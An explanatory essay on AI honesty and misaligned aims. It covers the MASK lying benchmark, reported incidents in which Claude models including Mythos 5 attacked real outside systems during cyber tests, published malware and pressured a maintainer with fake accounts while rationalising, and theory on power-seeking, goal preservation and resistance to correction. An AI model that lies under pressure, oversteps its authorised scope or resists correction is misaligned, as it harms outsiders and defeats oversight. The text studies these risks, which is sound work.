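MASK (Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge) is a test that keeps a model's beliefs fixed and gives it a reason to say something it doesn't believe. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) argue in *The MASK Benchmark* that many supposed tests of honesty measure accuracy. A model that knows more facts looks more honest on these tests because it gets more answers right, even if it would lie whenever that was useful.

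They define a model's belief as the answer it gives to a factual question when nothing pushes it to lie, provided its answers to related questions agree. A lie is a statement that differs from this belief and that the model intends someone to accept as true. These definitions don't require models to have beliefs the way people do.

Each of the 1,500 examples concerns a claim with a known answer, such as the US poverty rate in 2020 (11.4 percent). One prompt describes a situation in which a false answer would be useful, such as writing a press statement. Ren and colleagues also ask the model about the same claim three times in neutral terms, and add two indirect questions for yes-or-no claims. Another language model extracts the answer from each reply, and a program compares the answers. When the researchers labelled 150 examples by hand, their labels matched the automatic ones 86.4 percent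 of the time.

The possible results for the poverty rate include these:

| Answer to neutral questions | Answer under pressure | Accurate belief? | Honest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.4% | 11.4% | Yes | Yes |
| 11.4% | 4% | Yes | No |
| 4% | 4% | No | Yes |
| 4% | 11.4% | No | No |

In the last row, the model tries to deceive but accidentally tells the truth. MASK does not count a response as a lie if the model evades the question under pressure or if its answers to neutral prompts contradict each other.

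*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the six kinds of pressure that MASK's prompts use. Some prompts give the model a fact in private and encourage it to tell the user something else. Others ask it to invent statistics, continue a draft that contains falsehoods, or stand by a falsehood it has already told. The prompts never claim that there is new evidence, because that could change what the model believes, and an honest model would then change its answer too.

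Ren and colleagues tested 30 models widely used in early 2025. Among ten leading ones, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least often, in 26.6 percent of examples, and Grok 2 most often, in 63 percent. GPT-4o lied in 44.5 percent. None of the ten was plainly honest in more than 46 percent of cases, since many replies were evasive. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to be less honest (−0.60). All these models are now old, so their scores are a poor guide to current ones, but they show that a model's beliefs can become more accurate without the model becoming more honest.

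It is harder to tell from the lies what the models were aiming at. In most of the examples, someone wants the falsehood, so the aim that competes with honesty may just be to do as the user asks. A model might also treat a misleading press statement as something it is writing on another person's behalf. Ren and colleagues built the intent to mislead into the situations and did not check for it in each case. But they report that models acknowledged afterwards that they had lied, so the models were probably not just confused about the facts.

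### Three models that attacked real systems

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during tests. In each test, the model had to find a hidden piece of data, called a flag, in a fictional setting. The model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected to the real internet.

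Anthropic's first diagnosis was a false belief. In the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, the models had often called the internet a simulation. In September the company withdrew this diagnosis in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), conceding that it had relied too heavily on "what Claude said it believed". The new assessment found biased reasoning and recklessness, though the three models differed a good deal. (It also disclosed a fourth incident, which Anthropic has studied less closely.)

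Claude Opus 4.7 did not think it was in a simulation. It was looking for a fictional company, found a real one with almost the same name, and attacked it. When researchers interrupted the record of the attack at various points and asked, the model said 89 percent of the time that the company was real. But 75 percent of the time it also said that it had permission. To find out which belief mattered, they altered what the model had seen and let it continue:

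| What the researchers added | Any action against the real company | Actions that went beyond reading |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% | 21% |
| A record showing that the company was years old | 67% | 17% |
| A notice on the company's system forbidding access | 23% | 2% |
| A note from the user forbidding access | 0% | 0% |

If the researchers had tried only the company record, they might have concluded that Opus 4.7's beliefs made no difference to what it did, but its belief about permission did matter. The model held that belief carelessly. It questioned the belief in only 1.5 percent of reruns, yet when Anthropic asked who had given permission and whether it covered a real company, the model always admitted that it had none. The two notices are hard to interpret because they contain orders as well as information, and a model that obeys orders would stop even if it had never cared whether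 it had permission.

The second model, which Anthropic uses only for internal research, lost its target when the machine shut down on schedule. It tested whether the internet around it was real, wrongly concluded that the internet was a complete replica, and broke into neighbouring systems that it took to be part of the exercise. It stopped when it recognised the name of a real company. This was lucky, because when researchers reran the episode from that point, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5 percent of the time. It stopped every time when they inserted a sentence into its reasoning describing the situation as real, and never when the sentence described the internet as simulated.

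So this model's conclusion about the internet seems to have guided what it did, but the model had not weighed the evidence fairly. A separate copy, shown each piece of evidence on its own, judged that 66 percent of the pieces pointed to the real internet, while the model had judged only 31 percent that way in its original reasoning. When the instructions included an approved way to abandon a broken task, the model also took it every time, within four turns of losing its target.

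The third model, Claude Mythos 5, worries Anthropic most. It published malicious software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes that all of them belonged to security firms that scan new software. Copies of Mythos 5 that saw each piece of evidence on its own attributed 79 percent of it to real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 attributed 1 percent to real systems in its reasoning, described 72 percent as part of the simulation, and did not address the question for the rest.

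That gap alone does not prove bias, because the model had reason to expect a simulation and should have interpreted ambiguous signs in light of that expectation. Suppose it started with odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of a simulation, and each sign was twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. Ten independent signs would bring it to about even odds, and ten more would make it almost certain that the internet was real. A single good replica could explain many signs at once, but the model's confidence in a simulation should still have fallen as the signs accumulated.

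Shortly after Mythos 5 settled on its plan, it acknowledged in about 88 percent of its answers that it might affect real systems. By the time it published the software, it hardly ever acknowledged this.

Anthropic also reran the model from the point where it was about to commit to the plan. Adding signs of a real system raised the share of reruns in which it wrote that the internet might be real from about 11 percent to 88 percent. It went ahead in about 45 percent of reruns with or without those signs. In one rerun it wrote, "looks like the real index… or a very complete simulation… proceeding regardless". It dropped the original route every time only when given an explicit notice that it had reached a live machine on the public internet. In 22 percent of those reruns, it looked for a simulated route instead. This looks like the behavior of an agent that won't knowingly harm outsiders but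 accepts a high risk of doing so.

### Telling a model that its target is real

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had a similar incident that month, during an exercise in which it had deliberately left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. In the worst of these, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. AISI (2026) found that no real-world harm resulted.

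In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed this case. During a long task, a model occasionally replaces the record of its work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted the code and added as many as 16 pieces of information to it, including that the maintainer was a real person and was not covered by the exercise. They then either let the model continue, with a program in place of the internet, or stopped it and asked it about the maintainer.

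After about four such edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise, but its attack rate did not fall. With all 16 edits, it still attacked in all 25 reruns. When the researchers also added a section ordering it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25.

Suppose an agent gains 1 unit of utility from finishing a task and loses H units if doing so harms a real person. If it has credence p that the target is real, its expected utility is 1 − pH from going ahead and 0 from stopping. The table shows three agents that start with a credence of 0.1.

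| Agent | Expected utility of attacking at first | Credence after being told | Expected utility of attacking then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minds the harm (H = 5) and believes what it is told | 0.5 | 0.9 | −3.5 |
| Minds the harm (H = 5) but doubts what it is told | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Hardly minds the harm (H = 0.5) and believes what it is told | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.55 |

Only the first agent stops, so a model that keeps attacking is not simply a well-meaning one that lacked information. It could still be like the second agent or the third, and only the third has the wrong aims. Mythos 5's answers seem to show that it is like the third, since it said that the target was real, as the third agent would.

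However, a model's answer to a question may not express what guides it while it works, just as the preferences that models report do not always predict what they do. The gap between answers and actions also varies with the wording of the question. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked whether an attack would harm a real person, six of seven models often attacked in circumstances where they said the attack would do so. When they asked whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in only three models. Answers also vary with the audience. In Anthropic's own incident, the share of answers in which Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm rose from 13 to 27 percent when the question came as a private note that the operators would not read.

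The model may also have doubted the summary, and it would have been right to do so in the replay, where everything it encountered was simulated. But Mythos 5 mentioned in only 9 percent of these runs that its results might be simulated, so openly stated suspicion can't explain much, though the model could have had doubts that it didn't write down.

One of the 16 edits was a statement that nothing in the test network used the maintainer's software, so the attack could not lead to the flag. If Mythos 5 had believed the whole summary and its only aim had been to get the flag, it would have had no reason to continue, even if it did not care about the harm. Indifference to the maintainer therefore cannot fully explain why it continued. Either the model did not take in the summary, or it continued with its plan without reconsidering it.

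Anthropic found signs of such momentum. Its researchers reminded Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope, and varied how many turns passed before its next harmful step. The model stopped 90 percent of the time when the reminder came right before that step, 55 percent when it came one turn earlier, and 40 percent when it came three turns earlier. Without a reminder, it never stopped. This may be why a single notice worked in Anthropic's replay while 16 edits failed in AISI's. The notice came just before a decision, while the edits were scattered through a long summary that still listed the attack among the next steps.

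A model's reasons for holding back are another clue to its aims. Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent and Claude Opus 4.8 in 8 percent. When Claude Opus 5 held back, it mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. Mythos 5's restraint was mostly due to obstacles, so it isn't evidence that the model objected to the harm.

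Three Claude models newer than Mythos 5 attempted delivery in at most 1 percent of runs. Their aims may be better, but they were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment, which Mythos 5 considered in only 2 percent of runs. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89 percent of its runs that its results were fabricated. Its attacks still broke the rules of the exercise, but they are weaker evidence of what it would do to someone it believed was real.

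### Conclusions that suit the task

Both investigations describe Mythos 5's thinking as something like motivated reasoning, in which a person reaches a conclusion because it is convenient. Järviniemi and colleagues collected 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. In 90 percent of its answers, Mythos 5 took the project's file of instructions for an AI assistant as a sign that the maintainer was simulated, although many human programmers use such assistants. In 12 percent, it cited the date being 2026, which was the actual date. Other arguments were circular: a fair exercise must have a permitted way in, this seems to be the only way in, so it must be permitted.

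All the bad arguments favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Less capable Claude models made fewer of these arguments, so the problem was probably not a lack of ability. As its attack went on, Mythos 5 said more often that the maintainer was simulated and that the attack was useful. But when another model reviewed what Mythos 5 had seen in 25 of these runs, it found evidence against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 runs, and evidence for a link in only 1.

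These findings all concern what the model said, and its arguments alone can't show whether its beliefs were biased too. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint in favour of one option. The models often switched to that option and justified it without mentioning the hint. The researchers then trained probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. The probes could predict this behaviour before the model had written any reasoning, as well as another language model could after reading the full reasoning.

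The written argument is therefore a poor record of why the model chose its answer. But the model may have believed the answer, because a hint can be evidence. Someone who sees a teacher point to option C may sincerely come to think C is right. If the hint persuaded the model in the same way, only its explanation is misleading.

*The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) connects motivated reasoning with reward more directly. It studied models during reinforcement learning that pulled them away from principles they had learned. As they followed the principles less, a language model acting as judge classified more of their reasoning as motivated. A smaller judge did badly, and the researchers disagreed with a large proportion of its verdicts. Even the better judge read only the text, so the experiment shows that reward can shape the reasons a model gives, but it doesn't establish what the model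 believes.

If a belief must guide action as well as speech, the best evidence of a biased belief comes from Anthropic's internal research model. The model tended to interpret the evidence in favor of the conclusion that let it continue, and its actions depended on that conclusion. However, the inserted sentences may have worked partly as resolutions, since even a neutral one raised the rate of stopping from 5.5 to 14 percent. Mythos 5 is a weaker case because signs of a real system changed what it said much more than what it did.

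Anthropic also looked for beliefs that Mythos 5 had not put into words, using a tool that translates a model's internal activity into sentences. The model's reasoning called its surroundings simulated for 234 actions, and for 44 of these the translation indicated that the surroundings were real. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because the translations can contain fabricated details. Together with the private note, this evidence suggests that at least some of the confidence the model expressed did not reflect what it believed.

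Nobody has shown that reward produced the bias in either model. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favoured models that draw whatever conclusion helps them finish a task, whether or not it is true, but they had no detailed information about the training. Anthropic had this information but found no single cause. Biased reasoning appeared in some training runs but did not become more common as those runs went on, and adding more alignment training made it rarer. This counts against the simplest version of the suspicion, in which reward steadily strengthens the bias.

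## Why differing utility functions in capable agents are a safety concern

Correcting an agent's beliefs makes it safer only if it was doing harm by mistake. An agent with harmful aims will use better information to pursue them more effectively. Some researchers fear that a very capable agent of this kind could take control away from people. They argue that intelligence does not determine what an agent wants, and that agents with very different aims still need many of the same means, such as resources and continued existence. An agent also has reason to stop anyone from changing its aims. People need resources too, and would want to correct an agent with harmful aims, so the two sides would come into conflict, and the more capable side would probably win.

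### Many ends, similar means

The orthogonality thesis, named by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is the claim that an intelligent agent could have any ends at all. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, illustrates it with a brilliant machine that wants only to make paperclips or dance the Macarena. The thesis is only about which ends are possible. Gallow grants that an AI trained for a task may well be more likely to want to do that task than something picked at random, but he sets this aside to see what follows if we know nothing about its desires.

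Steve Omohundro and Bostrom argued for the instrumental convergence thesis, which says that almost any goal gives an agent reason to survive, keep its current goals, improve its own thinking, develop technology and acquire resources. For example, a machine whose only goal is to calculate digits of π can calculate more of them if it has more computers and nobody switches it off.

There are exceptions. If a machine's only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, hoarding resources would delay it. Gallow also distinguishes what would be useful to have from what is worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help him with most of his ends, but he doesn't try to become one because it would take too much time and he would probably fail. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it is to "promote"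 a goal, and that no existing account is suitable.

Thorstad (2026) points out in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that a catastrophe requires more than the pursuit of power. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, and he works for it, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. To conclude that AI will probably disempower humanity, we would have to show that many agents would want power enough to disempower humanity for it.

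### Keeping the same ends

The claim that agents protect their present desires has led to a separate dispute. Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose the desire overnight and never finish. If a blue wall is worth 1 to her and any other wall 0, pressing the button gets her 1 and not pressing it gets her 0.

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, argue that she would not be irrational to leave the button alone. She is painting the wall blue on the first day, when she wants it blue, and isn't painting on the second, when she no longer does. She therefore never fails to take the means to an end she has. In an online discussion of the paper, a critic replied that she makes her mistake when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall then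 and is choosing not to have one.

The critic is right about agents that maximise expected utility in the usual sense, because they rank whole futures by the utility function they have when they choose. But an agent that judged each day by whatever it wanted that day would have no reason to press the button. It might even prefer to give up painting for a goal it was certain to achieve. In the discussion, one author agreed that an AI might protect its goals for other reasons, and maintained only that instrumental rationality does not require it to.

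*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) formalizes Omohundro's argument. It concludes that letting an agent modify itself is harmless if and only if the agent foresees the effects of the change and judges them by its present utility function. But such an agent may also resist correction, as the rock-collecting agent did when it avoided the user.

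### The power-seeking theorem

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a version of the convergence thesis. The proof is about an agent in an environment with finitely many states, where each state has a reward and each action leads to other states with fixed probabilities. The agent follows an optimal policy, so it never makes a mistake.

A small example shows how the theorem works. An agent can enter a shutdown state, which it can never leave, or a corridor leading to three rooms, any of which it can stay in forever. It maximises its long-run average reward, so only the place where it ends up matters. Suppose the four final places have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order. Shutdown has the highest reward in 6 of the 24 possible assignments, and the agent avoids shutdown in the other 18. With 99 rooms, it would avoid shutdown in 99 percent of the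 assignments.

Turner and colleagues define "most" reward functions by starting with any reward function, swapping its rewards among the states in every possible way, and counting how many of the resulting functions favour each action. In Pac-Man, for example, an agent that dies immediately can reach only a single "game over" state, while one that stays alive can still reach thousands of possible final states. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, including ones unrelated to the game's usual score.

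They also define an agent's power as its average ability to achieve different goals:

Power(s) = [(1 − γ)/γ] × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Here V*(s) is the highest total discounted reward the agent can get from state s, R(s) is the reward for s, γ is the discount factor, and E is the average over possible reward functions. Suppose each state's reward is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, independently of the others. A shutdown state then has a power of 1/2. A state where the agent can either stay or move permanently to another has a power of 2/3, because the larger of two such numbers averages 2/3.

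For an agent that discounts later rewards, the theorem needs a stricter condition. The options that follow one action must include a copy of the options that follow the other, with only the names of the states changed. The action with more options then leads to at least as much power for most reward functions. If the agent can't reach the states involved in any other way, that action is also at least as likely to be optimal.

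Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal agents that care enough about the future will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. They say they do not yet formally understand when seeking power, in their sense, disempowers anyone else. They also note that real policies are rarely optimal, and that some reward functions are more likely than others because designers usually try to specify good rewards. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), includes a chapter that extends the theory from optimal policies to learned ones.

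Thorstad objects that the counting proves too little. Suppose the designers replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states where the agent only counts sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland has 97 states and there are still three rooms, the agent goes to Dreamland under 97 percent of the assignments. Either the danger is very easy to remove, or a sensible agent would see that the Dreamland states are all much the same. In the second case, we can infer little about what the agent will do from the number of states. A defender could count only the differences that matter to the agent, but that requires knowing something about its aims, which the theorem was not supposed to need.

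Thorstad also doubts that the swapped reward functions are relevant. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these numbers would make him a robber, and if blackmail and murder were added to the list, most of the possible swaps would make him a criminal. But he was no more likely to become a criminal because of this, since his values came from his upbringing, not a random draw. Likewise, if training reliably shapes an agent's aims, we need to know what the training does. The theorem is better evidence about an agent whose aims we can't predict at all.

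### How strong the tendency is

Gallow asks what would follow from a random draw of desires. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desire for each possible course of the world is an independent random number. These numbers all have the same average, and each is equally likely to fall a given amount above or below it. Sia's desires may also concern how she gets a result. For example, she might like calculating π but dislike stopping to seize more computers.

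In a single choice between two acts, Sia is equally likely to prefer either. This is little evidence for or against the convergence thesis, which concerns acts that put an agent in a better position for later choices. Gallow finds some support for the thesis when he considers sequences of choices.

In one case, Sia can keep her desires and then choose between prizes a and b, or change them and be certain to choose a. The three possible results are keeping her desires and getting a, keeping them and getting b, and changing them and getting a. If each is equally likely to be her favourite, she keeps her desires two times out of three. In another case, she sees a different prize each day and can take it or wait. With ten prizes, she takes the first day's prize only if it is her favourite, so she waits on that day 90 percent of the time.

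So Sia tends to keep her desires and to leave herself more choices. Under a further assumption about how her desires are distributed, she also tends to prefer acts that leave less to chance. Gallow finds no general tendency to survive or acquire resources. Sia's preference for more choices can even lead her to play Russian roulette, if each round she survives gives her another choice. He concludes that these tendencies give at best weak support to Bostrom's claim that catastrophe is the default outcome.

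Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends more of the original thesis. He measures an agent's power by the range of gambles over final outcomes that it can bring about. Suppose one position lets an agent bring about every gamble available in another, and also improve on each of them in every direction. Then every expected utility maximiser that isn't indifferent to all outcomes prefers the first position, and will accept some risk to reach it. Money, energy and computing power may give an agent this kind of advantage, although Tarsney admits this is an idealisation.

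Most real choices open up some possibilities and close off others. Tarsney proves that, for such choices, no measure of power can always predict which option an agent with unknown aims is more likely to choose. In his example, one position lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the others equally likely. Another lets it make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. The table shows the agent's expected utility if there are ten outcomes.

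| Agent | Can rule out one outcome | Can make one outcome more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please (one outcome is worth 0, the rest 1) | 1 | 0.92 |
| Hard to please (one outcome is worth 1, the rest 0) | 0.11 | 0.25 |

The agent that is easy to please wants protection from the one bad outcome, while the other agent wants a better chance of the one good outcome. No single definition of power ranks the two positions in a way that predicts both choices.

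The prediction is firmer when absolute power is within reach. Whatever an agent wants, it would do at least as well with the power to bring about any outcome as in any other position. Tarsney therefore thinks convergence matters most if future agents have a good chance of nearly absolute power, and less if they live among many rivals, as people do, because seeking power is then risky and rules out a quiet life. He adds that even a 50 percent chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about.

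An agent can also gain power without taking it from others. Tarsney describes friends ordering pizza who would all go along with anyone's suggestion. Each has complete power over the toppings without taking any from the others. Conflict starts when they want different toppings and won't give way.

### When the utility function leaves something out

An agent can cause harm even when its aims are less strange than making paperclips. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) consider a person who cares about several features of a world with limited resources, and an agent whose reward function covers only some of those features. The paper gives the exact conditions under which optimising any such incomplete objective indefinitely makes the person's overall utility arbitrarily low.

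Suppose a town has ten units of land, with x units used for farms and y for parks. People's utility is √x + √y, but the utility of the agent that manages the land is just √x. At first, farms and parks have four units each, and two units are unused.

| Farms (x) | Parks (y) | Agent's utility | People's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| 6 | 4 | 2.45 | 4.45 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.83 | 4.24 |
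| 9 | 1 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

The agent first turns the idle land into farms, which raises people's utility from 4 to 4.45. If a trial stopped there, the agent would seem to want what people want. After that, it can make new farms only by taking parks. Taking the first park lowers people's utility by just 0.07, because they still have three, but taking the last lowers it by 0.84. A less capable agent that could convert only the idle land would only have raised people's utility.

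In this example, people's utility can't fall below 3.16. If they valued parks at ln y instead of √y, their utility would fall without limit as the parks disappeared.

Leaving something out is much worse here than giving it the wrong weight. The best division for people is five units each for farms and parks, which gives them 4.47. An agent that gave parks half the proper weight would choose eight farms and two parks, and people would still get 4.24. Even if it gave parks a tenth of the proper weight, people would get 3.46. Thorstad observes that an agent which slightly overvalued green tea would be misaligned but hardly dangerous. However, the same proportional loss matters more when an agent controls more. This also applies to STARC's guarantee, which limits only the share of what is at stake that can be lost.

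Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people can do better if the reward function covers the whole state of the world, or if they can update it over time. The town could add parks to the agent's goals once all the idle land was in use. But this works only if the agent accepts the update, which is a loss according to its current utility function. Another approach is to limit how hard an agent optimises. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper among several that discuss this approach.

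Thorstad replies that capable models understand what people leave unsaid. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined an AI that gives everyone tumours because someone told it to cure cancer as fast as possible. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would do this, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Its answer is good evidence that a model can fill in an incomplete instruction, but weaker evidence about what the model would do during a task, since Mythos 5 often wrote that an attack would harm a real person and attacked anyway.

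### Useful false beliefs in more capable agents

The three explanations of the sick woman's confidence also lead to different predictions about what happens as an agent becomes more capable.

If a false belief is a fault, it usually makes the agent worse at achieving its goals, so learning and training tend to correct it. Richens and colleagues' theorem still allows that a competent agent can be badly wrong about rare events. Correcting the fault does not always make other people safer. For example, a robot that leaves a vault alone only because it wrongly thinks a camera is working will open the vault once it learns that the camera is not working.

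An agent that holds a false belief because it is useful will give it up when it finds a better way to get what it wants, as the patient would if she could have the drug. If the woman selling a painting learned to hide her thoughts from the dealer, she could still get 75 while knowing that the collector would probably stay away. The dealer would be no better off, even though her beliefs would now be accurate.

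An agent that values a belief as an end can keep that belief however capable it becomes. Suppose an agent runs a city's water supply. It values clean water, but it also gets a bonus of 0.2 for each day it is at least 80% confident that the water is clean. It is now 90% confident. A perfect test has a 10% chance of revealing contamination, which would take a day to clear, so testing lowers the agent's expected bonus by 0.02. It will order the test only if it expects to gain more than that from cleaner water. A more capable agent would have more ways to avoid the evidence, such as stopping other people from testing the water.

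An agent that values being sure that nobody objects to its work could also make that belief true by silencing everyone who objects. Its belief would then be accurate and well supported by the evidence, so no test of its accuracy would reveal a problem. As agents become more capable, differences in what they believe should therefore tend to shrink, while differences in what they want may remain.

### Law, bargaining and merged aims

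People also have different utility functions, yet most live together peacefully. They trade, obey laws and rarely have the power to impose their aims on everyone else. This is a good reason to doubt that different aims are dangerous in themselves.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare designing a reward function to writing a contract. Contracts are also incomplete, because an employer can't list everything an employee should do in every situation, but outside institutions and norms help fill the gaps. A removal company need not tell its workers to walk around a sleeping child, because they know what people expect and what would happen if they ignored it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose research on AI that can connect its instructions to these outside standards as people do.

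Such an agent would cope much better with an incomplete objective, but it could know a law without having a reason to obey it. People obey laws partly because they care about others and partly because others can punish them. An agent that did not care about others would have only the second reason, which would weaken as the agent became harder to punish. The comparison with human society is therefore most reassuring while no agent is much more powerful than everyone else.

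Bargaining has the same limit. Suppose an agent and a group of people both want ten units of a resource, each side's utility is the number of units it gets, and without a deal they would fight and destroy two units. John Nash proposed in 1950 that bargainers should choose the deal that maximises the product of their gains over having no deal. Here, each side would get what it would have after a fight, plus one of the two units saved by not fighting.

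| Agent's share of what survives a fight | Agent and people after a fight | Agent and people with a deal |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 4 and 4 | 5 and 5 |
| Three quarters | 6 and 2 | 7 and 3 |
| All of it | 8 and 0 | 9 and 1 |

Both sides prefer the deal in every row, even though they want the resource for different ends. But people get less as the agent gets stronger. In the last row, people get one unit only because a fight would be wasteful. If the agent could win without destroying anything, it would have no reason to offer them a share.

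Agents might also merge their aims by agreeing to maximise a weighted sum of their utility functions. If the town and its land agent gave their two functions equal weight, they would maximise 2√x + √y. They would then choose eight farms and two parks, giving people a utility of 4.24, which is much better than 3.16. If people's utility function had only a tenth of the agent's weight, people would get 3.44.

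An agent that wants to protect its present aims may still agree to merge them with another agent's, because it may expect to get more of what it now wants by agreeing than by fighting. But giving both sets of aims "equal weight" has no meaning until the parties agree on a scale for comparing them, and the stronger side may be able to insist on a scale that suits it. Each side must also be able to check that the other has adopted the merged aims. Artificial agents might find this easier than people do if they can inspect each other's code. In that case, they could also merge their aims with one another and leave people out.

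### Agents without a stable utility function

Current models may not maximise any stable utility function. Ajayi and colleagues found incoherent preferences in even the most capable models they tested. Thorstad notes that many arguments for convergence assume that agents do something like maximise expected utility, and the philosopher Adam Bales has questioned this assumption for AI. Tarsney uses it in his proofs, but is sceptical of the argument that enough optimisation must turn any agent into an expected utility maximiser.

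This is a serious objection to applying the theorems to present models. Turner and colleagues' result concerns agents that never make mistakes, and Tarsney's concerns agents with a fixed ranking of gambles. If a model's preferences change with the wording of a question, neither result helps much in predicting what it will do. The objection is less reassuring about future models, because developers want agents that can pursue a goal for days without losing track of it, and training for this may make their aims more stable.

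An agent whose aims change from one task to the next is unlikely to carry out a long plan to gain power, but it can still do harm within a single task. Mythos 5 published its malicious software during one exercise to get a flag that would have had no value to it the next day.
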